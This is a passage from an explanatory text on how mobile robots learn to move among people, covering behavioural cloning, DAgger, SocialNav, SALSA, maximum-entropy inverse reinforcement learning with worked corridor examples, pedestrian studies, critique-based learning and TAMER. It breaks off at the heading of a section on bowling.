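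Karnan and colleagues trained a policy this way on SCAND. It predicted the driver's path over the next ten metres and the next 20 joystick commands. On recordings held back from training, its paths had an average Hausdorff distance of 0.26 from the driver's, against 1.25 for the geometric planner move_base. Fourteen people met the Spot robot indoors, either standing in its way or walking towards it. They rated the cloned policy 4.39 out of 5 for being considerate and 4.71 for how safe they felt, against 2.86 and 2.89 for move_base. These were simple meetings with one person at a time, and Raj and colleagues later got much weaker results from a cloned policy in newly staged scenes.

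The squared loss works badly when demonstrators disagree. Suppose half of them steer left around a standing person, at +0.5 radians per second, and half steer right, at −0.5. A policy that always steers left has an average loss of 0.5, because it is wrong by 1.0 half of the time. A policy that drives straight at the person is always wrong by 0.5, so its average loss is 0.25. Minimizing the loss would therefore produce a robot that drives straight at the person, which no demonstrator did. According to Kadam and Parsa, many recent models avoid this by learning a distribution over actions and sampling from it, so that the robot steers left or right instead.

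The loss also weights every moment equally, so an error of 0.2 metres per second counts the same in an empty corridor as it does when the robot is a hand's width from someone's heels.

### How small errors compound

Cloning trains the policy on states that the demonstrator reached, but when the robot runs the policy, its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose the policy steers slightly too far left on the way to the queue. The robot is now closer to the wall than the nurse ever was, and its training covers little of what to do there. Its next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, which can take it even further from the states it was trained on. The robot's own actions cause this distribution shift, so it can happen even without a move to a new building.

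Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard limit on the damage. Let a run consist of T decisions, each costing between 0 (no harm) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the chance that the policy disagrees with the demonstrator in a state the demonstrator would reach. Then:

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

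A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in a ten-second run. If it makes one error per 1,000 decisions (ε = 0.001), the chance of at least one error during the run is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from an error and incurs a cost of up to 1 at each of the 100 decisions. The excess cost can therefore reach 0.1 × 100 = 10, out of a possible 100 for the whole run. Doubling the run to 200 decisions quadruples the excess cost to 40. If errors are spread evenly over the run, only half the run remains after an error on average, and the figure of 10 falls to about 5.

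The limit is much lower if the policy is equally accurate in the states it reaches itself:

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + uTε

With the same numbers this is 0.1 × u, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct any mistake at once, u is about 1 and the excess cost is at most 0.1. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u is 100 and the limit is 10 again. A robot can easily recover from drifting ten centimetres towards the wall, but it can't undo knocking somebody over, however much extra data it is trained on.

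### DAgger

To make a policy accurate in the states it reaches itself, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

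The researchers tried it on a racing game with a track floating in space, where a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. With plain cloning, recording more laps from the human expert didn't reduce the falls, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because its expert always jumped well before reaching them and the demonstrations never showed Mario standing right next to one.

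Later theory puts conditions on this advantage. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, in the worst case, being able to question the expert does not improve on plain cloning. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) explains that DAgger regains its better guarantee if mistakes are recoverable, which is the role of u above. DAgger should therefore help a robot near people most in the awkward positions that come before an accident, when it can still recover.

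Researchers also disagree about how much compounding error matters in practice. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) says that with continuous actions, such as speed and steering, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, far faster than T². *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that some of DAgger's observed advantage may be unrelated to run length, and notes that most comparisons do not isolate the effect of the loss function.

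*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning performed much worse as runs got longer, and that DAgger declined less. It suggests this happens mainly because the policy cannot represent what the expert does, and less because it has too few examples. If so, recording more of the nurse's driving would not help much where she reacts to things the robot cannot sense. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding error had a significant effect only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations. The hospital team would have far fewer, with six queue crossings in SCAND.

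### Why labelling is hard beside real people

DAgger requires the robot to make mistakes. In the racing game, the program put the kart back in the middle of the track after each fall, but in the corridor, the robot would have to drive badly among real people so that the nurse could say what it should have done.

She would also find it hard to answer. She would have to name a speed and a turning rate for each moment while the robot did something else, without seeing whether her choice would have worked. Labelling from a recording afterwards is safer but laborious. One lap of the kart track produced about 1,000 states, which at five decisions a second is little more than three minutes of driving. She also could not tell from a recording how people would have responded to a different action. For Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues avoided this work by using a planning program as the expert,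 because it could simulate the game's future exactly. No such program exists for people in a coffee queue. Versions of DAgger in which a supervisor takes over the controls make the labels easier to give.

Other remedies change what the policy predicts. Kadam and Parsa report that action chunking, or predicting a short sequence of actions at once, reduces compounding error. Chunking is now standard for models that handle objects, while most navigation models still predict one step at a time. Near people, a robot that completes a one-second sequence before checking its sensors again can react a second late. Kartal, Kilic and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation*, instead train on whole trajectories, so that the loss reflects how errors accumulate. Their method beat other learned methods in simulation and on recorded data.

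In simulation, a robot can make mistakes without hurting anyone. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues turned their walking videos into simulated streets where the robot could choose its own path while the pedestrians repeated their recorded movements. A policy that copied the camera's motion reached its goal in 55.3% of test clips and hit a pedestrian in 32.1%. A policy trained by trial and error in the same scenes reached its goal in 91.4% and hit a pedestrian in 4.4%. A policy trained first by copying and then by trial and error reached its goal in 90.0%, so starting with demonstrations did not improve the success rate in this case.

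Recorded pedestrians never react to the robot, so Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this matters by also training policies with two kinds of simulated pedestrian that do. In a separate simulator with reacting crowds, the policy trained on plain recordings still did best, with an 81.2% success rate compared with 58.1% and 70.0% for the other two. It then succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on a real four-legged robot. These results are good evidence that the method works for passing and avoiding people, but much weaker evidence that it works for the coffee queue, where the robot has to learn that people step aside when it approaches slowly. The recordings can't show this because the people in them never step aside for the robot.

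### SocialNav

Vision-language-action models apply copying on a much larger scale. They start from a network that already connects images with text, and learn from demonstrations to output robot actions. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav*, trained one for navigation on about seven million samples. The demonstrations come in three layers:

- 2.0 million trajectories from internet video, for variety.
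- 1.7 million from simulated scenes, including recoveries from bad positions.
- 340,000 from real robots, with SCAND among the sources.

About three million more samples teach the model about scenes. They include 1.2 million hand-drawn outlines of places where people may walk, 825,000 AI-generated explanations of navigation decisions, and a million general questions about images.

The recovery trajectories substitute for the near-misses that good drivers leave out of their demonstrations. The program moves the robot's starting point to one side of a correct path and turns the robot 45 to 90 degrees off course. It then draws a route that rejoins the path five metres ahead. Nobody has to label the data, but these routes only show the robot how to get back to a walkway, not how to get out of a group of people politely.

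Training has three stages. The model first learns from the video, the simulations and the scene data. The researchers then freeze the part that interprets images and text, and train only the part that outputs movements, using the real-robot data. The last stage is reinforcement learning with a written reward, so it goes beyond copying. That reward adds up terms for social compliance, similarity to an expert's path, smoothness and progress. The social term is

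social reward = 2 × σ((d_robot − d_expert) / 0.5)

where d is the average distance in metres from the nearest off-limits ground, such as a lawn or a traffic lane, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Matching the expert's distance earns 1.0, and keeping half a metre farther away earns about 1.46. People do not appear in this term at all.

In simulated places that were new to the model, SocialNav succeeded in 86.1% of runs, compared with 47.8% for CityWalker, the best of the earlier models. Success meant getting within three metres of the goal with at most two collisions. SocialNav's compliance scores were 82.5% by distance and 82.9% by time, compared with 36.1% and 36.6% for CityWalker. On a real robot, it succeeded in 51 of 60 trials at a street crossing, an office park and a shopping mall, compared with 37 for CityWalker.

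Compliance here means staying on ground where pedestrians may walk. A failed run scores zero, which exaggerates the gap between the models. Dividing each compliance score by the success rate shows that, in successful runs, SocialNav spent about 96% of the distance on permitted ground and CityWalker about 76%. A robot that drove through a coffee queue could get full marks, since the queue stands on permitted ground. The simulated pedestrians also follow their own routes and do not cooperate with the robot.

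Most of the performance came from copying. Before the reinforcement learning stage, the model already had 84.4% success and 78.2% compliance by distance. That stage added about three successes in 180 test runs. Without the scene data, it reduced compliance from 69.8% to 68.1%.

Writing a reward that accounts for people is not simple either. When Wang, Nguyen and colleagues penalised their policy for coming within 1.2 metres of a pedestrian, it hit pedestrians in 11.5% of runs, up from 4.4%.

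### SALSA and what a cloned model does with people

A cloned model might steer around a person only as it would around any obstacle. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this on OmniVLA, a navigation model with seven billion parameters. They edited SCAND images to replace pedestrians with objects such as bins, traffic cones and potted plants in the same positions. The model did not systematically change its speed, how much space it left or which side it passed on.

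The model did take a wider detour when the researchers increased the contrast between the same pedestrian and the background without moving the pedestrian. By that logic, somebody in a grey coat against a grey wall would get less room than somebody in a bright jacket.

The researchers then tested whether the model had failed to recognise people or had recognised them without changing its actions. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether a network's internal signals carry a given piece of information. One probe distinguished person scenes from object scenes, most easily around the network's ninth layer. Another predicted an approaching near-collision with about 74% accuracy from any layer. The model therefore represented both the person and the danger, but its actions reflected neither. However, the object images had been edited and the originals had not, so the first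 probe may have partly detected traces of editing.

SALSA, the team's method, makes two repairs. The social repair feeds signals from the ninth layer directly to the part of the network that chooses actions. It then trains the model on 26,663 pairs of matching person and object scenes, with a penalty of

max(0, 0.15 − (c_person − c_object))

where c is the clearance, in metres, that the model leaves. The penalty disappears once people get at least 15 centimetres more room than objects. Another penalty discourages the model from changing its path when only a pedestrian's clothes, pose, age or gender change.

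Because a recording shows what happened next, the safety repair can find the smallest clearance in roughly the second after each frame. If that clearance is above 0.3 metres, the model still learns to copy the driver. Between 0.15 and 0.3 metres, it learns to take a much slower path in whichever of 25 directions leaves the most room. Below 0.15 metres, it learns to stop. This adds the stopping that the demonstrators left out, but the researchers chose the thresholds themselves rather than taking them from anyone's driving.

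The team tested the model on 4,902 SCAND frames from recordings it had not trained on. A frame counted as a near-collision if the planned path came within 0.6 metres of any obstacle. The last column of the table shows how reliably the model's behaviour distinguished a person from a matching object.

| Version | Near-collision frames | Person–object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original cloned model | 2,460 | 52.8% |
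| Social repair only | 2,580 | 96.0% |
| Safety repair only | 1,043 | 36.0% |
| Both repairs | **334** | 93.0% |

The two repairs together cut near-collision frames by 86.4%. The social repair alone made them slightly more common, probably because its penalty depends only on the difference in clearance, which the model can increase by passing closer to objects. Consistent with this, average clearance fell from 0.79 to 0.68 metres under that repair. With both repairs it rose to 1.38 metres, and the model still made 96.7% as much progress towards its goals as the human drivers. The progress figure matters because NoMaD, an older model in the same test, had only 511 near-collision frames but barely advanced towards its goals.

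Despite the 93% accuracy, the repaired model gave people an average of only 4.5 centimetres more room than matching objects, a difference a pedestrian would be unlikely to notice. The training target was 15 centimetres.

The near-collision figures also come from replayed data, so the robot never follows the model's path. At each frame, the program gets a path from the model, checks it against a laser scan from that moment, and then moves on to wherever the human driver went. Errors therefore cannot compound, and nobody can react to the path the model chose. Because each scan shows only where people are at that moment, the check counts someone who is about to walk clear as an obstacle and misses someone who is about to step into the path. The frames are also not independent, since one awkward encounter can produce many near-collision frames. At three frames a second, 4,902 frames amount to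 about 27 minutes.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also ran the model on a real four-legged robot. In the logged encounters with a pedestrian, the repaired model reached its goal in all five trials without a collision. The original reached it in one of five and had one collision. The repaired model also did better in the replay test, but five trials are too few to estimate how often the repaired robot would hit somebody, and the researchers say it still needs testing in denser crowds.

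## Work out what the demonstrator was trading off

Behavioural cloning copies the nurse's actions but doesn't infer her reasons for them. Suppose she steers the robot a metre out of its way so that it doesn't brush past a visitor. A cloned policy may learn to make that detour, but the recording doesn't show whether she would also have gone three metres out of the way. To predict that, the team has to estimate how much extra distance she would accept to give people more room.

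Inverse reinforcement learning estimates such trade-offs. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with the behaviour and looking for a reward or cost function that would explain it. The robot can then use that function to plan in places where nobody has driven it.

### From paths to weights

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the most widely used version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in 2008. It has four steps:

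1. Choose features, the measurable things that the demonstrator might care about. For a path down a corridor, these could be its length and how far it intrudes into somebody's personal space. The cost of a path is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights.
2. Assume that the demonstrator picks each path with a probability proportional to exp(−cost). A path that costs 1 more than another is then about 2.72 times less likely.
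3. Start with arbitrary weights and compare the model's predictions with the demonstrations. If the model predicts more intrusion than the demonstrator showed, raise the weight on intrusion. If it predicts less, lower the weight. Repeat until the averages match.
4. Give the finished cost function to a planner, which looks for the cheapest path in each new scene.

In symbols, with features f and weights w:

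cost(path) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

P(path) = exp(−cost(path)) / Z

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + step size × (predicted average of fᵢ − observed average of fᵢ)

Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. As Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues explain in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, matching the averages in this way also finds the weights that make the recorded paths most probable.

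Step 2 allows for lapses. If the method assumed that the nurse always took the best path, her passing close to someone on one of ten otherwise identical trips would imply that both paths were equally good. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds on the 2008 method, partly because that method allows for imperfect demonstrators.

"Maximum entropy" refers to how the method chooses among models that fit equally well. Suppose the nurse has three paths of 10, 11 and 12 metres, and her trips average 11 metres. She might always take the middle path, alternate between the shortest and the longest, or take each a third of the time. The method picks the last option because it is the most evenly spread, and so adds no assumptions beyond the average. If she always takes the middle path, the team can't tell that from average length alone and needs another feature.

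### A worked example

A visitor is standing in the corridor. Path A is 10 metres long and passes 0.5 metres from her, 0.7 metres inside her 1.2-metre personal space. Path B is 11 metres long and stays outside that space. The nurse takes Path B nine times in ten.

Under the model, the ratio between the two probabilities depends only on the difference in cost:

9 = exp(cost of A − cost of B)

cost of A − cost of B = ln 9 = 2.20

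If the weight on length is fixed at 1 and the weight on intrusion is w, path A has a penalty of 10 + 0.7w and path B has a penalty of 11. The difference, 0.7w − 1, equals 2.20, so w = 4.57. The nurse's choices imply that a metre of intrusion is as bad as 4.57 metres of extra travel.

Step 3 reaches the same answer gradually. With w at 0, the model predicts that she takes the shorter path 73% of the time, which gives an average intrusion of 0.51 metres. Her actual average was 0.07 metres. With a step size of 1, w rises by the difference, 0.44, and further rounds bring it to 4.57.

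If the detour is 3 metres instead of 1, path B has a cost of 13 and path A still has a cost of 13.20, a difference of only 0.20. The predicted chance that the nurse takes the detour is then 1 / (1 + exp(−0.20)), or about 55%. By contrast, a planner that always chooses the lowest-cost path would take every detour shorter than 3.2 metres and none longer.

Fixing the weight on length at 1 may look like a harmless choice of units, but it affects the prediction. The nurse's nine-to-one ratio gives one equation with two unknown weights, and many pairs of weights satisfy it:

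| Weight on length | Weight on intrusion | Takes the 1 m detour | Takes the 3 m detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.85 | 90% | 77% |
| 1 | 4.57 | 90% | 55% |
| 2 | 6.00 | 90% | 14% |

The team needs to record a different choice, because a thousand more recordings of the same one would not show which row is right. They could offer the nurse the 3-metre detour. If she took it 55 times in 100, the second equation would set the weight on length at 1. They could also offer her two paths in an empty corridor that differ only by a metre in length. She should take the longer one 38%, 27% or 12% of the time, depending on which row is right.

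More trials of the original choice would still make the estimate more precise. If "nine in ten" comes from only ten trips, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%. Even with the weight on length fixed at 1, the weight on intrusion could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 10.

### Learning from pedestrians

A real corridor has far more than two paths, and people change theirs in response to each other. In 2012, Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues at the University of Freiburg began to model this in *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation*, which applied maximum-entropy learning to whole trajectories of interacting pedestrians. Kretzschmar and colleagues published a fuller version in 2016.

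Their model assigns a single cost to everybody's movements together. Its features include travel time, speed, acceleration, and closeness to walls and other people. Other features cover decisions such as which side to pass on and whether to walk through a group. Step 3 is difficult with this model because the predicted averages cover every combination of paths that everyone could take. The researchers estimated these averages by sampling separately for each likely arrangement of who passes whom on which side.

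The researchers trained and tested the model on two sets of recordings. In one, four people spent an hour walking between newspaper articles that they had to memorise, which produced 81 joint trajectories. The other contained 71 joint trajectories recorded at a hotel entrance. On held-out recordings, the model predicted people's positions better than two standard hand-built pedestrian models, even after the researchers tuned those models to the same data.

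Ten people also watched animations and judged whether each showed real pedestrians. They judged 79% of the real recordings to be human, along with 68% of the model's trajectories, 40% of those from the 2012 version and 35% of those from the social force model, which treats pedestrians as particles that attract and repel each other. The animations couldn't test whether people would be comfortable around a robot that moved this way, which is harder to achieve than looking human in an animation.

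The researchers then put the model on a robotic wheelchair. In one hallway test, two people walked towards it side by side, leaving no gap. A planner that treated them as fixed obstacles would have stopped. The learned model predicted that they would make room, and the wheelchair got past. In another test, a pedestrian kept to the side the wheelchair had planned to use, so the wheelchair switched to the other.

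A simulation compared the learned model with a conventional planner that assumed people would keep walking at constant speed. When set to stay 0.8 metres from people, the conventional planner had to stop in 60% of time steps. When set to stay 0.2 metres away, it hardly ever stopped but came within 0.16 metres of someone on average. The learned model never stopped and kept at least 0.34 metres away on average. But the test favoured the learned model, which was built on the assumption that people cooperate, because the simulated pedestrians were replaying movements they had made around a real person and so had already left room for whoever took that person's place.

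Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that modelling everyone jointly does not scale to a few dozen people. They instead trained a single robot, using a neural network in place of the weighted sum. In recordings of crowds, they replaced one pedestrian at a time with the robot, while everyone else moved as recorded.

Earlier neural-network methods had to run the robot through many new simulated trips after each change to the reward. Baghi and Dudek's method reused old trips and converged after about 100,000 simulated steps, whereas the method they compared it with had only begun to converge at 10 million. Training took 7.2 hours instead of 28.4.

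On recordings it had not trained on, the robot entered people's personal space less often than the pedestrians it replaced. Baghi and Dudek suggest this is because real pedestrians walk close to their friends, while the robot always travels alone. The robot also reached its goal without a collision more often than the comparison method. However, the simulation treated people as discs only 0.2 metres across, much narrower than a real person, so it would have missed many collisions. The researchers did not test the method on a real robot.

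### Teaching an army robot where to drive

Pedestrian recordings supply thousands of examples, but a soldier teaching a robot in the field may have time to give only a few. Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment, of the US Army Research Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University, addressed this problem in *Robot Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2018).

A person drove a Clearpath Husky, a small wheeled robot, along the kind of route it should take. The robot used its sensors to map each patch of ground as obstacle, road or grass. Blurred copies of the map recorded how close each patch was to the other kinds of ground, so the robot could learn to drive "on the road but near the grass" using a weighted sum. An extended report, *Robot navigation from human demonstration* (2022), gives results for three behaviours.

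The researchers scored each run by the average distance from the robot's path to one that a person had driven between the same two points, so a lower score is better. The table gives the mean score for a route or the range across several routes.

| Behaviour | Demonstrations | Ordinary planner | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road edge, training site | 6 | 4.11 m | 3.04 m |
| Road edge, new site, nine routes | the same 6 | 1.50–5.91 m | 1.13–4.17 m |
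| Covert driving, one route | 4 | 5.20 m | 1.42 m |
| Avoiding danger zones, three routes | 12 | 1.05–1.70 m | 0.78–1.68 m |

The covert result is the most impressive. In the last few hours of their field trials, the researchers recorded four drives that kept close to buildings, retrained the robot and tested it on a different route. The road-edge behaviour also transferred from a wooded road junction to a mock village, where the learned cost did better on eight of nine routes, though two of those eight had only one trial each. The robot's GPS was also sometimes off by two or three metres. The researchers corrected for this by aligning the start of each path, but the smaller differences in these two behaviours still deserve little weight.

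The ordinary planner considered only obstacles, so it wasn't designed to keep to the road edge or avoid a danger zone. The comparison therefore shows that the robot learned the demonstrated behaviour, but not that inverse reinforcement learning is better than other teaching methods. The maps also had no feature for people, so the experiment shows how quickly a robot can learn where to drive but doesn't test whether it can learn to behave appropriately around people.

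Three demonstrations were not enough when the researchers taught the road-edge behaviour from scratch in the field. The robot drove onto the grass, then behaved correctly after a fourth demonstration. The researchers limited each retraining to 30 seconds, but *Improving Autonomous Robotic Navigation Using Imitation Learning* warns that approaches like this one may need a lot of training. Both can be right, because a weighted sum of a few map features needs much less training than a neural network for a crowd.

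### What researchers use in 2026

These experiments are dated, but their mathematics is still in use. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, uses the same probability rule and weight adjustment to infer constraints on behaviour.

Researchers often set the rewards by hand for recent robots that move among people, rather than learning them from demonstrations. *RANGER* (2026) trains separate social skills with hand-written rewards, including one for keeping a 0.65-metre margin around groups in conversation. Vaglio and colleagues chose the balance between efficiency and social behaviour through preliminary training runs. In effect, the researchers guess the weights and check whether they like the result, which inverse reinforcement learning was meant to make unnecessary. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* warns that rewards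 for particular social behaviours can tie a robot too closely to one style of navigation.

One reason to avoid inverse reinforcement learning is the computation it requires, since it has to solve the planning problem repeatedly as the reward changes. For this reason, Kartal and colleagues train on trajectories directly, though they acknowledge that learned rewards can capture complex behaviour. Baghi and Dudek reduce the computation by reusing old trips, but they don't eliminate the problem.

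### Several rewards fit the same behaviour

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the inverse problem ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour. If a reward gave every path the same score, every path would be best, so that reward would explain any demonstrator who always did the best thing. The maximum-entropy method rules out that reward. In the worked example, equal scores would predict a 50:50 split, but the nurse's split was 90:10.

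Demonstrations can't show which of two explanations is right when both predict the same driving. Suppose the nurse keeps the robot to the left throughout the hospital corridor. She may be following local custom, or avoiding the coffee counter on the right. The team can use either explanation in this corridor because both predict her driving perfectly. In a corridor with the counter on the left, however, following custom would keep the robot on the left, while avoiding the counter would move it to the right.

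The best remedy is to record demonstrations in places where the explanations predict different behavior. Another is to keep several candidate rewards instead of choosing one. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning estimates how probable each reward is, and Kim and Pineau used it in *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to learn a cost function for a robotic wheelchair in crowds. The hospital team could run its planner with each plausible set of weights and ask the nurse for another demonstration wherever the paths differ much.

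### Features that nobody supplied

The method can only weight features it has. The Husky's worst road-edge result came on a narrow road where its map showed no grass alongside, and the robot left the road. Later, the researchers marked out danger zones, and the robot planned a path through one. It learned to avoid them only after the researchers added the zones to its map as a new feature and gave two more demonstrations.

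When a robot moves near people, the missing feature may be the relationship between them. *Ecological Data Reveal Imbalances in Collision Avoidance Due to Groups' Social Interaction* (2024) describes earlier findings that pedestrians tend to cut between two people who are not interacting, but avoid doing so when the two are talking or seem close. If distance is the only feature, the robot can't tell these cases apart, and the weight it learns will be a compromise that suits neither. The study also found that the more a pair interacts, the less it swerves for others, so a robot should expect such a pair to swerve less for it too.

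A neural network can reduce this problem by combining simple inputs into features that nobody thought to define. Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, used one to learn a reward from a large set of pedestrian tracks. But Yildirim and Ugur (2022), in *Learning Social Navigation from Demonstrations with Conditional Neural Processes*, point out that such methods still assume somebody knows which inputs matter. If the robot doesn't detect which way people are facing, it can't work out who is talking to whom, even with a larger network. Wigness and colleagues note that these flexible rewards also need more demonstrations, so they kept to a weighted sum.

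With a weighted sum, a missing feature at least leaves visible errors. Suppose the fitted model predicts the nurse's route well around people standing alone but badly around pairs. The team can look for what the scenes with bad predictions have in common.

### People walk differently near robots

Models trained on pedestrian recordings are built on the assumption that people will treat a robot as they treat each other. In *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots*, Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados (2026) tested this with recordings of crowds in Europe, North America and Asia. In lighter crowds, people left about 0.23 metres more room around a robot that moved at up to 4.7 kilometres an hour than around other pedestrians. In denser crowds, they left about 0.05 metres more. The extra room grew roughly in line with the robot's speed. Around a mostly stationary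 robot, the differences were small and inconsistent.

If the visitor in the worked example wanted the extra 0.23 metres of space from a robot, path A would intrude by 0.93 metres instead of 0.7. With the same weights, the longest detour worth taking would rise from 3.2 metres to about 4.2. A robot that learned only from how people pass each other would therefore pass too close. However, the main evidence comes from a vehicle with a person riding on it, and people may leave a different amount of room around an empty delivery robot.

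Other parts of a pedestrian model seem to carry over well. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues found that people turned, accelerated and changed speed in almost the same way near robots as near each other. A team might therefore keep most of the model and re-estimate only how much room people want at several robot speeds.

Some people are drawn to robots rather than avoiding them. In *PeRoI*, Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025) recorded 18,669 pedestrian trajectories at two outdoor sites with no robot, a stationary robot or a moving one. They labelled each response to a robot as avoidance, neutrality or attraction. Their pedestrian model has a separate, learned force for the robot and treats attraction as a temporary change of destination. It predicted people's movements better than older versions of the social force model. But only 260 of the trajectories involved a moving robot, and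 the researchers removed people who lingered or walked in circles, which may have excluded those most attracted to the robot.

The robot's own behaviour also affects how people treat it. In *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot*, people responded to a robot programmed to follow human avoidance rules much as they would to another person. In an earlier experiment, people had mostly given way to a robot that didn't react to them. Pedestrian data may therefore suit a robot better once it moves like a pedestrian, at least when two paths cross.

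Teams can avoid much of the problem by learning from encounters with the robot itself. The nurse's joystick recordings qualify because the people in them are reacting to the robot, although they may also be reacting to her. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues (2020) had participants push on the robot's force-sensitive shell to show how they wanted it to go around them, then inferred a reward from the pushes. This measures the bystander's own preference instead of a driver's guess at it, but every example requires a willing participant, while a camera above a busy square can record thousands of pedestrians in a day.

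## Score and compare what the robot does

Judging a robot takes less effort than pushing on its shell, and people can do it from a distance. But it is hard to tell what a judgement refers to, because one press of "bad", or one choice between two attempts, covers several seconds of driving.

### Flagging the bad stretches

In *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2007) split teaching into two phases. The teacher first demonstrates the task. The robot then attempts it, and the teacher flags the parts it did badly.

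Their policy is a nearest-neighbour lookup. The robot stores every state-action pair from the demonstrations, finds the stored state closest to its current one, and repeats the paired action. When the teacher flags a stretch of behaviour, the program traces each flagged moment back to the pair that supplied the action and from then on treats that pair as farther away than it is.

Suppose the robot is approaching the coffee queue and two stored pairs are close to its present state. The pair "drive at 0.4 metres per second" is at a distance of 0.5, and the pair "slow to 0.1 metres per second" is at 0.7, so the robot drives on and the nurse flags it. If a flag doubles the distance, the first pair is then 1.0 away and the robot slows down next time. In an open corridor, the first pair might be at 0.2 and the second at 0.9. Doubling 0.2 gives only 0.4, so the robot still drives at 0.4 metres per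 second.

The teacher doesn't need to know any of this. Argall and colleagues argue that people are generally better at judging a performance than at judging an algorithm. They tested the method on a simulated robot intercepting a ball, and critique improved both its success and its efficiency. In a follow-up, *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2009) report that the learner came to exceed its teacher on both measures. It can do so because flags can filter out the poor parts of the teacher's own demonstrations as well as the bad matches.

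However, flagging can only make this kind of policy choose a different stored action. If the nurse never demonstrated a slow approach, flagging can't produce one. Corrections, which the 2009 work also tested, can supply the missing action.

### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people score the behaviour while it was happening. Their method is called TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. It learns to predict the trainer's score and repeats this loop:

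1. Predict the score that the trainer would give to each available action in the present state.
2. Take the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the trainer gives a score, compare it with the prediction and adjust the predictor. If the trainer gives none, change nothing, because they may have stopped paying attention.

TAMER uses only the next score, not the sum of future ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program has to work out which earlier actions led to a reward that arrived much later. Knox and Stone leave that work to the trainer, who can foresee what an action will lead to and score it straight away. The nurse might press "bad" when the robot speeds up three metres from the queue, because she knows it will startle a visitor. If she waits until the visitor jumps, she will penalise whatever the robot was doing just before, which could well have been braking.

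The loop also has no separate step for trying new actions. The robot takes the action with the highest predicted score. If the trainer keeps scoring that action badly, its predicted score eventually drops below that of another action, and the robot switches. This produces less random behaviour than most trial-and-error learning, but the robot may switch to an action that nobody has scored in this situation, which is a drawback when it is in front of a group of people.

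Knox and Stone had nine people train the program to play Tetris, after two practice runs each. At least a quarter of the trainers could not program. By the third game, the program cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The other learning programs they compared it with cleared five or fewer at that point, though some cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. A system called APPLE uses predicted scores to choose settings for a geometric planner instead of choosing actions directly.

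### Sharing out a late "bad"

A Tetris player places less than one piece a second, so it is obvious which move a score refers to. A robot may make ten decisions a second and will have moved on to other actions by the time the nurse presses the button, so it is harder to tell which action the score refers to.

TAMER handles this by spreading each score over recent actions, in proportion to the chance that the trainer meant each one. Knox and Stone assume that nobody can react in less than 0.2 seconds. For a simulated car that made a decision about every 0.15 seconds, they gave equal probability to every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. With the same window, a robot that decides every 0.1 seconds would share a "bad" among four actions:

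| Action started | What the robot did | Share of the "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s before the press | drove forward | 0.25 |
| 0.5 s before | drove forward | 0.25 |
| 0.4 s before | drove forward | 0.25 |
| 0.3 s before | turned left | 0.25 |
| 0.2 s before | turned left | 0 |
| 0.1 s before | turned left | 0 |

The simplest predictor stores one number per action for this situation, and each number starts at 0. "Bad" counts as −1, so the error is −1. The program multiplies the error by each action's total share and by a step size, here 0.2. The prediction for driving forward falls by 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and the one for turning left falls by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

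The left turn lost 0.05 even though it may have been what the nurse wanted. More presses reduce this problem, because the action the nurse objects to keeps appearing in the window while the others vary. For example, if the next "bad" follows three more forward actions and a right turn, driving forward falls to about −0.28, while the left turn stays at −0.05 and the right turn drops to about −0.04. If the robot always turned left just after driving forward, the two actions would be much harder to separate.

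### Fifteen minutes of bowling

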